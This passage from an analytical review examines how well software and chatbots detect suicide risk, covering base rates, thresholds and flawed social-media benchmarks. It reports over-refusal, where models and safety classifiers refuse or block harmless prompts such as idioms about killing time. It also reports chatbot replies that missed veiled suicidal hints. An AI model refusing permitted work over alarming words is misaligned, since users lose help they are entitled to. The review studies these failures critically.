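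The solution is to label a random sample independently of the detector. A plain random sample is inefficient, because 10,000 ChatGPT messages would contain about five cases. Dobi and colleagues instead sample more heavily from content that a risk model scores as suspicious, then reweight the results so that the scores don't bias the estimate. This raised the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. A language model labels the samples, and people check some of its labels.

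Even so, reviewers need to check many messages to measure the false-positive rate. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once that rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, which for OpenAI's messages would be 0.005%. A standard rule of thumb is that reviewers who find no false flags among *n* harmless messages can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 3/*n*. They would therefore need about 60,000 harmless messages without a false flag to show that the rate is below 0.005%.

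### Most people with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide

Even when the system reads a message correctly, suicide remains unlikely, as follow-up studies have found for decades. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) cites a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false positives.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* states that about 13.2 million American adults, or 5.2%, reported serious thoughts of suicide. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that about 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023. Even if everyone who died had been among the 13.2 million, fewer than 4 in every 1,000 people in that group would have died that year.

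The odds form gives a similar answer. In McHugh and colleagues' results for people outside psychiatric care, expressed ideation has a likelihood ratio of 0.22 / 0.04 = 5.5 for later suicide. The US suicide rate in 2022 was 14.2 per 100,000, so expressed ideation would raise the chance of suicide within a year to about 78 per 100,000, which is still less than one in a thousand. This estimate is rough because many of the studies followed people for much longer than a year and ideation with a plan probably carries more risk.

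Like NICE, Nielssen and colleagues want services to offer every patient adequate care instead of selecting patients by risk. A chatbot can follow this advice by replying kindly to anyone who seems distressed. It can't use scarcer or more intrusive responses, such as contacting a relative, for everyone, so for those a company has to decide how likely danger must be before it acts.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

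Let *q* be the probability that a person is at risk, given everything the system has read. C_fp is the harm done by responding to someone who is not at risk. C_fn is the harm that follows from not responding to someone who is, and that the response would have prevented. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_fp, and doing nothing has an expected cost of q × C_fn. Responding is better when the second amount is larger, which happens when

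q > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A company that accepted this ratio should respond to a message with a 4% chance of expressing ideation, although 96% of such responses would be false alarms. A threshold also implies a ratio. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that anyone who sets a threshold of 5% is treating a miss as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

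The threshold applies to each message separately. A batch of flags with an average PPV of 4% may include many messages with only a 0.5% probability of being real cases, and these should not trigger the response. The system's probabilities must also be *calibrated*, meaning that about 2% of the people it scores at 2% really are cases. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) says that the suicide-prediction literature has almost entirely overlooked calibration.

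The right threshold for a chatbot depends on how much harm the response does when it is mistaken. The harm ratios in this table are invented. The last column gives the specificity at which the average flag would just reach the threshold, assuming 90% sensitivity and OpenAI's base rate of 0.15% of weekly users.

| Response | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold | Specificity needed |
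|---|---|---|---|
| A gentle question | 200 | 0.5% | 73% |
| A helpline banner | 50 | 2% | 93% |
| An alert to a relative | 9 | 10% | 98.8% |
| A police visit | 1 | 50% | 99.86% |

A mistaken question takes the user a moment to answer, and the answer can correct the mistake. A banner takes up space and may be irritating, but it doesn't alert anyone else. An alert reveals something private to another person, and that can't be undone. A police visit brings strangers with legal powers to the user's home. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police at that time, citing privacy.

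C_fn counts only the harm that the police visit would have prevented, so a ratio of 1 does not mean that an unnecessary visit is as bad as a death. A visit may prevent very little if the person is in no immediate danger or if a friend could have helped just as well. What counts as a case also depends on the response. Suicidal thoughts are enough to justify a gentle question, but a police visit makes sense only if the user may act within hours. That is far rarer than having suicidal thoughts, so a police visit requires even higher specificity than the table suggests.

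*Net benefit* combines the error rates and the harm of false flags into one figure. It is the number of correct flags minus the number of false flags, with each false flag weighted by threshold / (1 − threshold). In the example of 800 million users, there are 1.08 million correct flags and 7.99 million false ones. For the banner, each false flag counts as a fiftieth of a correct one, so the net benefit is equivalent to about 920,000 correct flags. For the police visit, each false flag counts as much as a correct one, so the net benefit is about −6.9 million, which means the visits do more harm than good. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues that net benefit, rather than PPV, should decide whether a model is worth using for an outcome as rare as suicide.

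The cost simulations that Spittal and colleagues discuss can also be stated as thresholds of this kind. Seyedsalehi and Fazel report that follow-up contact was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, and cognitive behavioural therapy if at least 1.7% would. They accept that false alarms can tire clinicians until they stop paying attention, but say that a low PPV may not matter if the label does no harm. Fazel helped develop one of the prediction tools he and Seyedsalehi defend, but Carter and colleagues, who oppose risk categories, make much the same point about low PPV.

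The hardest part of choosing a threshold is agreeing on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Seyedsalehi and Fazel expect clinicians and patients to disagree about this, and a company has its own interests. If families sue over missed cases and nobody sues over an unnecessary banner, the company has a reason to set its threshold lower than its users would. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* reports that health systems also choose a threshold partly by how many patients they have the staff to help.

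### Reviewing flags a second time

A second check raises PPV because it starts from a much higher base rate. In the example with 800 million users, 12% of the people the system flags are true cases, compared with 0.15% of all users. Suppose a human reviewer reads each flagged conversation with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. This review has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the PPV from 12% to 71%. Reviewers would correctly confirm 972,000 true cases and wrongly confirm about 400,000 of the nearly 8 million false flags.

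Adding the second check also lowers sensitivity from 90% to 81%, because only people flagged by both checks count as flagged. The number of missed cases rises from 120,000 to 228,000. A company can catch some of these cases by making the automated check less strict, but the reviewers then have more to read.

Reviewing nine million conversations a week, at five minutes each, would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

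ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature follows the same logic on a smaller scale. Only users who have chosen a contact can set off an alert. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT notifies the user when automated monitoring has flagged a conversation for human review, before anyone decides whether to alert the contact. The private notice can therefore have a lower threshold than the alert. The sample alert also warns the contact that the system may have misinterpreted the conversation, which may reduce the harm of a mistaken alert.

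Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If the reviewer reads the same ambiguous sentence and misunderstands it in the same way, the second check adds little. If the reviewer made every mistake the software made, the PPV would stay at 12%. A better second check uses new information, such as earlier conversations or the user's answer to a direct question. A "yes" raises the odds considerably, but a "no" is only weak evidence of safety.

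## Benchmarks made from labelled social-media posts

Most published figures for how well software recognises suicidal language come from benchmarks, which are collections of labelled texts that researchers use to compare systems. The texts are usually public posts from Twitter or Reddit. Researchers search for phrases such as "want to die", or copy posts from a forum about suicide. They then have people label the posts, train a program on most of them, and count how often its labels for the rest match the human ones.

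The best F1 scores on these benchmarks exceed 0.95 and look far better than any result in the follow-up studies of patients, but a program can score well by agreeing with an annotator who read the same post, whatever the writer later did. Positive cases are also common in these benchmarks, ranging from 13% of an early set of tweets to half of a more recent set of Reddit posts, whereas OpenAI estimated the rate in ChatGPT messages at 0.05%. Researchers often discard posts on which annotators disagree, and these are likely to be the hardest to classify.

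### Tweets that mention suicide

O'Dea, Wan and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting suicidality on Twitter*, collected tweets containing suicide-related phrases over two months in 2014. A mental health researcher and a computer scientist independently read each tweet in a sample of about 1,800. They labelled a tweet "strongly concerning" if it convincingly expressed serious suicidal thoughts, "safe to ignore" if it gave no reasonable sign of risk, and "possibly concerning" if they were in doubt. Of the tweets, 57% were labelled possibly concerning and 14% strongly concerning. Agreement between coders was 0.55 on average, measured by kappa, and all the coders found the task difficult.

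The classifier's recall was 53%, so it missed nearly half of the tweets that coders had rated strongly concerning. The abstract says that it "correctly identified 80%" of them, but that figure is its precision. The test set was also small, with probably about 26 strongly concerning tweets.

A team at Cardiff University addressed idiom directly by giving flippant references to suicide their own class. The other six classes were possible suicidal intent, campaigning, information or support, memorials, news reports, and none of these. At least four crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) labelled each tweet, and the researchers kept only tweets on which at least three-quarters of the workers agreed. The team first published this work in 2015 and extended it in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter* (Burnap, Colombo and colleagues, 2017).

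The best classifier had an F1 of 0.73 across all classes and 0.69 for suicidal intent. It missed 20 of the 78 suicidal tweets and classed 15 of those 20 as flippant (a joke or an exaggeration), even though their meaning was clear to most annotators. It also labelled 11 of 177 flippant tweets as suicidal.

Burnap and colleagues later drew 2,000 new tweets from a full year, but three in four annotators agreed on only 1,121 of them. The classifier found 65% of the suicidal tweets in that group. It could not be scored on the other 44% of the sample, which had no agreed label. They also ran the classifier on 1.9 million tweets, apparently from England, that contained the team's search phrases. The classifier labelled 5.7% as possibly suicidal and 48% as flippant, such as a wish to die over a television programme or a missing brand of crisps. A search for suicidal phrases therefore seems to return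 about eight flippant tweets for every serious one.

A classifier can fail on non-serious tweets and still get a high score. In *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter*, two people and BERT, an early language model that can be trained to sort texts, judged whether tweets were about actual suicide or off-topic. BERT's F1 for tweets about actual suicide was 0.96 against either person's labels, but it recognised only 13% of the tweets that one person considered off-topic and 16% of those that the other did. Agreement between the two people was also limited, with a kappa of 0.44, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of judging whether a tweet is serious, sarcastic or metaphorical.

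### Levels of risk on Reddit

Researchers then began grading each user's risk instead of flagging individual tweets. *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) introduced what became known as the University of Maryland dataset. It covers people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit peer-support forum for anyone who has suicidal thoughts or is worried about someone else.

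Four specialists in suicide assessment read the SuicideWatch posts of 245 users and rated each user's risk as none, low, moderate or severe. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81. This measure corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of raters. Crowd workers rated 865 users, including the same 245, and their alpha was 0.55. The table compares the two groups' consensus ratings.

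| Experts' rating | Crowd: none | Crowd: low | Crowd: moderate | Crowd: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (36 users) | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Low (50) | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 |
| Moderate (115) | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 |
| Severe (44) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 |

The crowd rated 96 people as severe, more than twice as many as the experts did, and most of the difference came from people the experts rated as moderate. The experts also disagreed with one another about neighbouring levels. Two of them worked from detailed instructions and two from a short description of the categories. Of the 58 people the first pair rated as low risk, the second pair rated 34 as moderate.

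Shing and colleagues trained a program on the crowd's labels and tested it against the experts' labels. It had a macro-F1 of 0.46, close to the crowd's 0.50. The researchers consider overrating risk preferable to underrating it if someone will review the flagged users.

*CLPsych 2019 Shared Task* (Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition based on this dataset, in which 15 teams received the posts of 621 crowd-labelled users. The best official macro-F1 was 0.48 when programs used only the SuicideWatch posts, and 0.46 when they could also use everything else the users had written on Reddit. A program that rated every user as severe would have scored about 0.15.

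The organisers used crowd labels for the test as well as for training, partly because fresh ones would be easier to obtain for a repeat of the competition. A good score therefore shows that a program agrees with the crowd, which may not mean that it judges risk correctly. F1 is the same whichever set of ratings is the reference, so the experts in the Maryland study would have scored 0.50 against the crowd's labels for their 245 users. If the competition's labels were similar, the winning program matched the crowd about as well as four suicide specialists would have. A program that scored 0.90 would have learned to rate people as the crowd did, and so would also tend to rate moderate risk as severe.

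Another widely used Reddit set comes from Gaur and colleagues, who in 2019 had four psychiatrists label 500 users. They took three classes from the C-SSRS (ideation, behaviour and attempt) and added two, "supportive" and "indicator". The indicator class was for people who used the language of risk, or mentioned a divorce, an illness or a bereavement, in sympathy with someone else and with no wish to harm themselves. Researchers could have used this class to test whether a system can tell alarming words from actual risk. But they removed it in a follow-up study, *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021), because the annotators labelling the users' individual posts disagreed about it so often. This left 448 users.

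*TrustMH-Bench* (2026) uses the Reddit C-SSRS data to test large language models. Its prompt defines ideation as thoughts of suicide "including preoccupations with risk factors" such as the loss of a job or relationship. A model that follows this definition could give the ideation label to someone who is only venting about being fired, and that answer might be marked correct.

### When the forum gives the answer away

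Some of the highest scores come from datasets in which nobody labelled the posts individually. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) used 231,998 Reddit posts, half from r/SuicideWatch and half from r/teenagers. Every r/SuicideWatch post counted as suicidal and every r/teenagers post as non-suicidal. A father asking r/SuicideWatch how to help his son would therefore be labelled suicidal, and a teenager telling r/teenagers that she wanted to die would be labelled non-suicidal.

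A classifier can do very well on this dataset without recognising suicidal intent. Training fits it to whatever best separates the two halves of the dataset. Posts on SuicideWatch are nearly all about suicide, despair or getting help, while most posts by teenagers are about something else, so topic alone separates them well. Topic is then what machine-learning researchers call a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not what the label is supposed to mean. A classifier that relies on topic would probably flag a news report, a bereaved sister's message and a novelist's question if they were about suicide.

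BERT had an F1 of 97.4% on these posts and classed 96.7% of the SuicideWatch posts as suicidal. The second figure seems too high, because the experts in the Maryland study saw no evidence of risk in 15% of the SuicideWatch users they assessed and only low risk in another 20%. The comparison is rough, since the experts rated users rather than individual posts, but it suggests that BERT had partly learned to recognise posts from the forum.

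Song and colleagues tested GPT-5 without training it on the forum labels, and its F1 ranged from 71% to 88%, depending on the prompt. When prompted for a balanced expert judgement, GPT-5 classed 85% of the SuicideWatch posts as suicidal. Some of the other 15% may have been from people who were not suicidal. Prompting it to be highly sensitive raised recall to almost 100%, but the F1 of 71% implies that it also flagged about four in five of the r/teenagers posts.

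A dataset of this kind also contains little idiom or venting that could confuse a classifier. Burnap's team found so much flippancy because it searched for suicidal phrases. Posts taken from a general forum, whatever their wording, seldom mention death at all. A classifier could therefore wrongly flag every post like "this exam makes me want to die" and still have a high specificity. The Maryland team's comparison group contained even less venting, because it left out anyone who had posted on a mental health forum, including those on depression and anger. (Song's team did add a check for metaphor to its own two-stage system, which it also tested on DeepSuiMind, a set of invented posts that hint at suicide.)

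Scores drop sharply when the programs aren't given posts that reveal the topic. Shing's team tried to distinguish future SuicideWatch users from other Reddit users by their posts outside mental health forums in the days before the future users' first SuicideWatch post. F1 was about 0.65, with the two groups nearly equal in size. In a similar task in the 2019 competition, which also required classifying the level of risk, the best official macro-F1 was 0.27. The drop is partly because the programs lose an easy clue, and partly because many people in distress don't mention it in a forum on cooking or football.

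A fairer test would compare posts on the same topic with similar wording, for example posts by people who say they want to die and mean it and posts by people who say it about their homework.

### Whether the labels describe the person

Forum membership is a *proxy label*, a convenient stand-in for a fact about the writer that researchers can't check. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues tested three such proxies for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019). Models trained on them did well on more data of the same kind but poorly on posts by patients with a clinical diagnosis. The result doesn't carry over exactly to suicidal thinking, which is a passing state rather than a diagnosis. But the models failed partly because people who reveal a condition online differ from patients in general, and that difference probably affects suicide datasets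 too.

Other researchers have based their labels on the writers' own answers. In *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual Facebook posts* (2020), Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues compared 83,292 posts by 1,002 Facebook users with the users' answers to a suicide-risk screen. A model predicting the answers directly from the posts had an AUC of about 0.62. A second model, which first estimated personality, life difficulties and psychiatric disorders, had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75. These scores are close to those of the clinicians and hospital-record models that Nock and colleagues tested. Most Facebook posts are unrelated to suicide, so this task was harder than reading a disclosure, but the results show how much of an apparent advantage can disappear when the reference label comes from the person.

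*Validating Machine Learning Algorithms for Twitter Data Against Established Measures of Suicidality* (Braithwaite, Giraud-Carrier and colleagues, 2016) reported a better result. The study compared the Twitter feeds of 135 people with their answers to standard questionnaires, and its program was right in 92% of cases. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and when few people are at risk, even a program that never flags anyone can have high accuracy.

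Burnap's team compared the number of tweets its classifier labelled suicidal each day with the number of suicides in England and Wales that day, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.06). The only statistically significant result was a very weak correlation for women. The researchers warn that a single day may be too short a period. The people who tweeted were mostly not the people who died, so the comparison is weak evidence about any one writer, but it makes it hard to treat a count of such tweets as a measure of suicide in the population.

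### Language models on graded posts and group chats

Newer benchmarks avoid some of these problems. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) took all 516 of its posts from r/SuicideWatch, so a model could not separate the classes by topic. Kim, a psychiatrist, sorted the posts into four levels: no clear personal risk, ideation, behaviour (such as considering a method), and attempt or immediate danger. Two other psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts, and all their ratings were within one level of his.

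The researchers first tested OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for self-harm and other kinds of harmful content. Its F1 was 0.86 for separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones, but 65% of the posts were in the higher levels, so putting every post there would have scored 0.79. Macro-F1 over all four levels was 0.40, because the service assigned too many posts to the most severe level. A language model with a prompt that defined each level in clinical terms scored 0.56. Kim wrote that prompt before labelling any posts, but some of the improvement may still come from matching one psychiatrist's way of reading posts. Asking a model to reason step by step lowered its score on these long posts and raised it on shorter statements written by clinicians.

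The ideation level in this benchmark covers passive suicidal thoughts "or significant distress", so venting and a wish to be dead can have the same label. A perfect score would therefore not show that a model can tell them apart.

*SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to chat. It contains 13,312 stretches of conversation from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. The researchers searched for messages containing risk-related words and added the surrounding messages, so the harmless examples contain those words too. In one, a player talks about dying after losing a game, and a friend's reply makes the meaning clear.

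More than 40 language models were tested on six classes of posts. The table gives the percentage of posts in each class that each of four models recognised after seeing a few labelled examples. The depression class, which covers misery, loneliness or anxiety without suicidal intent, is the closest to venting.

| Model | Harmless | Depression | Ideation | Methods or plans | Attempt | Incitement or abuse | Overall |
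|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73% | 80% | 85% | 92% | 45% | 77% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 50% | 77% | 88% | 82% | 84% | 75% |
| Kimi-K2 | 77% | 66% | 86% | 92% | 58% | 59% | 73% |
| GLM-5.1 | 92% | 42% | 67% | 90% | 59% | 76% | 71% |

The four models' overall accuracy varies by only five points, but they make very different mistakes, so comparing them on overall accuracy would not show a company which kind of user each one fails. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest overall accuracy but missed more than half of the suicide attempts. GLM-5.1 was the least likely to mistake a harmless conversation for something worse, but it misclassified most of the depressed ones.

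These figures probably overstate the models' performance. To label conversations on a large scale, the researchers had 17 language models vote on each one and accepted a label only if at least two thirds of the votes agreed. They excluded the other 36% of conversations from training and testing. Many of those were borderline or sarcastic, and such messages are the hardest to tell from real risk. Some of the models that voted, including both DeepSeek models, were also tested, which may have given them an advantage.

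Removing the rest of the conversation and leaving only the suspicious message slightly lowered macro-F1 for most models. GPT-5 fell from 72% to 69% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 76% to 73%, while GLM-5.1 did slightly better without the context. Wang and colleagues still call context essential, and their other experiment supports that claim better. They took 600 conversations that most models classified correctly when given the full text, and showed eight models only the first part of each. After 30% of the messages, the models recognised at least 87% of the harmless conversations but only 27% to 52% of those involving an attempt. Evidence of an attempt often came late, after a long stretch of depressed talk, so a system that classifies conversations early would miss many of the most urgent cases.

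The researchers also examined 469 mistakes by Gemma, an open model from Google. In the largest group, 205 mistakes, Gemma put conversations without real risk in another class, most often ideation. People in these conversations had often used suicidal words to joke or express frustration. Gemma also confused plans with attempts, possibly because people who talk about their own plans often mention someone else's past attempt.

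## Tests built on figurative, coded and indirect language

Most collections of posts contain too few jokes and complaints to measure mistakes like Gemma's well. Researchers have therefore built tests from harmless questions with violent words, teenagers' exaggerations and suicide memes. Other tests contain messages that hint at suicide without naming it. Judging a program requires both kinds of test, because it could catch every hint by flagging everything or avoid misreading any joke by flagging nothing.

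### One idiom in three kinds of system

Suppose someone writes, "They've moved the meeting to 6 on a Friday. Kill me now."

A keyword filter checks only whether a message contains a phrase from a list. *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (2024) reuses a list of 50 phrases that O'Dea's team drew up, including "kill me now", "last day" and "time to go". A filter using this list would flag a message that says "kill me now" about a meeting, and a post about the last day of term.

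A *fine-tuned classifier* is a language model trained further on labelled examples. It computes a score from the whole message, so "meeting" and "Friday" can lower the score while "kill me" raises it. Whether it flags the message depends on the training examples and the cut-off. If the classifier learned from posts in which "kill me" was nearly always serious, it might give this message a score of 0.6, which is high enough to flag it at a cut-off of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

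A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It might write that the complaint has an everyday cause, that the phrase is a common exaggeration and that nothing else suggests a wish to die. It can also use earlier messages, if it has them. The joke would look more serious if the same person had written an hour before that they saw no point in waking up. But the model's instructions can override its reasoning. Song's highly sensitive prompt, for example, tells it to choose "suicide" whenever the case is unclear. A sensible explanation can also be wrong. One of the men in Hofmann and Wagner's interviews laughed off his remarks about killing himself, and his family believed him.

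### False alarms on idiom

Some early chatbots refused harmless requests because of a single alarming word. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 250 safe questions in ten groups of 25, plus 200 unsafe ones for contrast. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, is paired with "kill a person".

One group consists of 25 questions that use figures of speech, such as killing time at an airport. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 refused three of them outright and partly refused another 17, typically by objecting to violence and then answering the harmless question. Meta withdrew that prompt after criticism, and without it the model refused one question outright and eight in part. GPT-4 answered all 25. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to *lexical overfitting*, meaning that a model reacts too strongly to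 particular words.

Recent models rarely refuse the safe questions in XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused between one and seven of the 250. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, refusal rates were still 15% to 45%.

Some refusals also come from a safety classifier that is separate from the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, a similar set, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. A company could therefore teach its chatbot to understand idiom and still have most of its false alarms, if the classifier continues to react to the literal words.

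XSTest contains only questions, though, and refusing to answer is a different mistake from suspecting that the person asking is suicidal. A model that answers a question about how to kill time at an airport may still mistake the idiom "kill me now" for a sign of suicide risk.

Few studies directly report how often a model mistakes idiom for suicide risk. In one that does, Burnap's classifier labelled 11 of 177 flippant tweets as suicidal. *Triaging Casual From Critical* (Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) came close to providing such a rate, using private Instagram conversations from 151 people who had used the site as teenagers. It divided conversations about self-harm or suicide into disclosures about oneself, talk about others, and hyperbole such as "This homework is killing me!"

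A small language model identified whether a message concerned self-harm or suicide with 99% accuracy, but was only 89% accurate at sorting messages into three classes, which included disclosures and hyperbole. Giving it the surrounding 15 to 20 messages raised the three-class accuracy to 91%. That figure doesn't show how often the model mistook hyperbole for a disclosure, or the reverse. The paper also leaves unclear which of these two classes was larger, because its text counts 1,262 disclosures and 498 hyperbolic conversations, while its table reverses the two numbers.

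In *Just a Scratch*, Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2025) marked the casual and serious phrases in 5,206 posts. They also rated how likely each of 100 emojis is to accompany either kind of phrase. They rated the face with tears of joy as highly likely in casual posts and moderately likely in serious ones, because people also use it to hide pain.

Their labels rarely reflect that overlap. All 2,707 posts in the "not self-harm" class contain a casual phrase and none contains a serious one, while only 34 of the 2,499 self-harm posts contain a casual phrase. A model trained on these posts could learn to treat a joke as a sign that the writer is safe. The jokes may also be easier to recognise than real ones. ChatGPT wrote 1,000 of the posts, and one joke in the dataset, about a coffee spill, has "Dark Humor" in its title and includes the reassurance "it's all in good fun".

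Memes are a harder test because nearly all of them are jokes, yet some of the people who post them are probably suicidal. In *FigSIM*, Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026) took 1,049 memes from a Reddit forum for suicide memes and graded what each one expressed on a scale based on the C-SSRS. Annotators agreed moderately well (kappa = 0.65). The researchers then ran three commercial or open moderation tools on the memes. The table gives the share each tool flagged for suicide or self-harm.

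| What the meme expresses | Microsoft Azure | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts | 30.4% | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Wish to be dead | 27.1% | 31.2% | 24.3% |
| Suicidal ideation | 61.9% | 38.6% | 47.5% |
| Planning | 56.0% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| Attempt | 66.1% | 42.8% | 57.5% |

Azure flagged memes with no suicidal thoughts slightly more often than memes that expressed a wish to be dead, and Llama Guard barely distinguished the two. Some flags on the memes without suicidal thoughts may be reasonable, since a moderation tool also has to protect viewers, and a meme can be disturbing without revealing anything about the person who posted it. But the tools were poor at detecting passive ideation, missing about seven in ten or more of the memes that expressed a wish to be dead.

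Song and colleagues tried to give a classifier explicit information about figurative language. In the first stage of their system, BERT reads every post. If the post is short and BERT's score is clearly high or clearly low, that decision stands, which settled about 68% of the Reddit test posts. For each of the rest, a large language model fills in a form that records:

- whether there is suicidal intent
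- how severe the distress is
- whether the writer mentions a plan
- whether the language is metaphorical
- whether there is a hint of farewell
- a short explanation

For "exam is killing me", the form should record a metaphor and no intent. The system turns the form's answers into numbers, using only the length of the explanation and not its content. Several simpler classifiers then use these numbers to vote alongside BERT, which has half of the total weight.

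The two-stage system raised F1 on the Reddit posts from 97.4% to 98.0%, entirely by catching more posts from r/SuicideWatch. In a second version, three differently prompted copies of a language model vote in place of the simpler classifiers. Neither version reduced false alarms. The published scores imply about 215 false flags among 11,597 r/teenagers posts for BERT alone, about 245 for the two-stage system, and about 420 for the second version. The metaphor field might still help with jokes, but these experiments tested it poorly, because r/teenagers posts contain little idiom about death and the main experiments did not include a version without the field.

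### False alarms on venting

None of these tests reports how often a system mistakes venting for suicidal thoughts. XSTest was not designed to include distressed writers. The Instagram study and *Just a Scratch* contrast serious language with casual language, and the meme scale goes straight from no suicidal thoughts to a wish to be dead. None of these three has a separate category for a person who is exhausted but neither joking nor suicidal.

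The closest figures come from the Telegram groups, where four language models correctly identified between 42% and 80% of the depressed conversations, but they don't show how many of the rest the models labelled suicidal. Vignettes about patients who are distressed but not suicidal test more directly whether models mistake distress for suicide risk.

People also often vent to chatbots during mental health crises, when a mistake matters most. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had used a chatbot during such a crisis and found that 44% had used it to vent, such as by ranting or journaling. About a quarter had not wanted to burden another person. These people reported being in crisis, so a system can't treat venting as a sign that someone is safe, either.

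A prompt can make over-flagging worse. The most conservative of the three prompts that Song's team wrote instructs the model to assume that a post is not suicidal and not to flag pure venting. But its examples of suicidal posts include "School is overwhelming me, I can't cope anymore", which expresses exhaustion but no wish to die. A model that follows this example will flag many overwhelmed students.

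People also talk about suicide in the abstract. *PsyGUARD* (2024), a system for Chinese online counselling, has a separate non-suicidal category for messages in which people explore the idea of suicide without necessarily intending it. A system without such a category has to label a philosophical question about death as either suicidal or irrelevant.

### Misses on veiled risk

DeepSuiMind, on which Song's team also tested its system, contains only posts that hint at suicidal thoughts. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the posts. They based the posts on a psychological test that measures how quickly people associate themselves with words for life or death, and on a list of distorted ways of thinking, such as treating one failure as proof that everything will fail.

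For each post, the researchers combined some of these patterns with everyday images, such as a warm coffee or a blank screen, and often a source of stress, such as bullying or losing a job. They told the model to write casually in the first person and to hint at wanting to disappear without mentioning death directly. They based other posts on real Reddit posts that psychiatrists had labelled as ideation. Two annotators read every generated post, and the researchers kept the 1,308 that both considered suicidal. In one, the writer watches an excited child in a queue, can't remember feeling that way, and imagines fading out like the end of a film.

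Li's team then had eight language models reply to the posts, and GPT-4 judged the replies. A suitable reply had to offer more than general reassurance, avoid making the writer feel worse or depend on the AI, and encourage them to seek help from other people.

| Model | Suitable replies | Replies scoring below 60 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.7% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 64.1% | 1.2% |
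| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.8% | 13.6% |

In the worst replies, the model seems to have missed the hint entirely. One post described death as a comfort, and the reply praised the writer for "a remarkable shift in perspective". But the table does not measure detection, because a model that recognised the hint and responded kindly could still fail for not suggesting that the writer talk to someone.

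A second experiment makes this more likely. The researchers told the models that the writer had "existential concerns" and that they should respond carefully. Low-scoring replies became rarer for seven of the eight models, but so did suitable replies for six of them. DeepSeek-R1's share of suitable replies fell from 61% to 34%. If the models' only problem had been failing to notice distress, a warning should have helped. But this warning did not mention suicide and may have led some models to reply philosophically. All eight models are also several generations old.

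Song's team did measure detection on these posts, using a copy of the dataset that contained 1,605 of them. BERT flagged 88%, and the two versions of the two-stage system flagged 99.4% and 99.9%. GPT-5 flagged 52% when prompted for a balanced expert judgement, 56% with the conservative prompt and 99% with the highly sensitive one. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, flagged at least 94% with every prompt.

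Every post in DeepSuiMind counts as suicidal, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. GPT-5 scored 99% with the same prompt that led it to flag about four in five r/teenagers posts. Its lower scores may partly reflect a stricter standard of evidence, which is reasonable when a writer never mentions death. The labels can't show whether that standard was too strict, because no real people wrote the posts and could be asked what they meant.

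Chen and colleagues also include harmless memes and test newer models. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of these at grading severity, with a macro-F1 of 0.72 after seeing a few labelled examples. It tended to rate the mildest memes too high and the most severe too low. Chen and colleagues link the low ratings to figurative language, and report that Gemini underestimated severity in 60% of one group of ironic memes and in five of six metaphorical ones.

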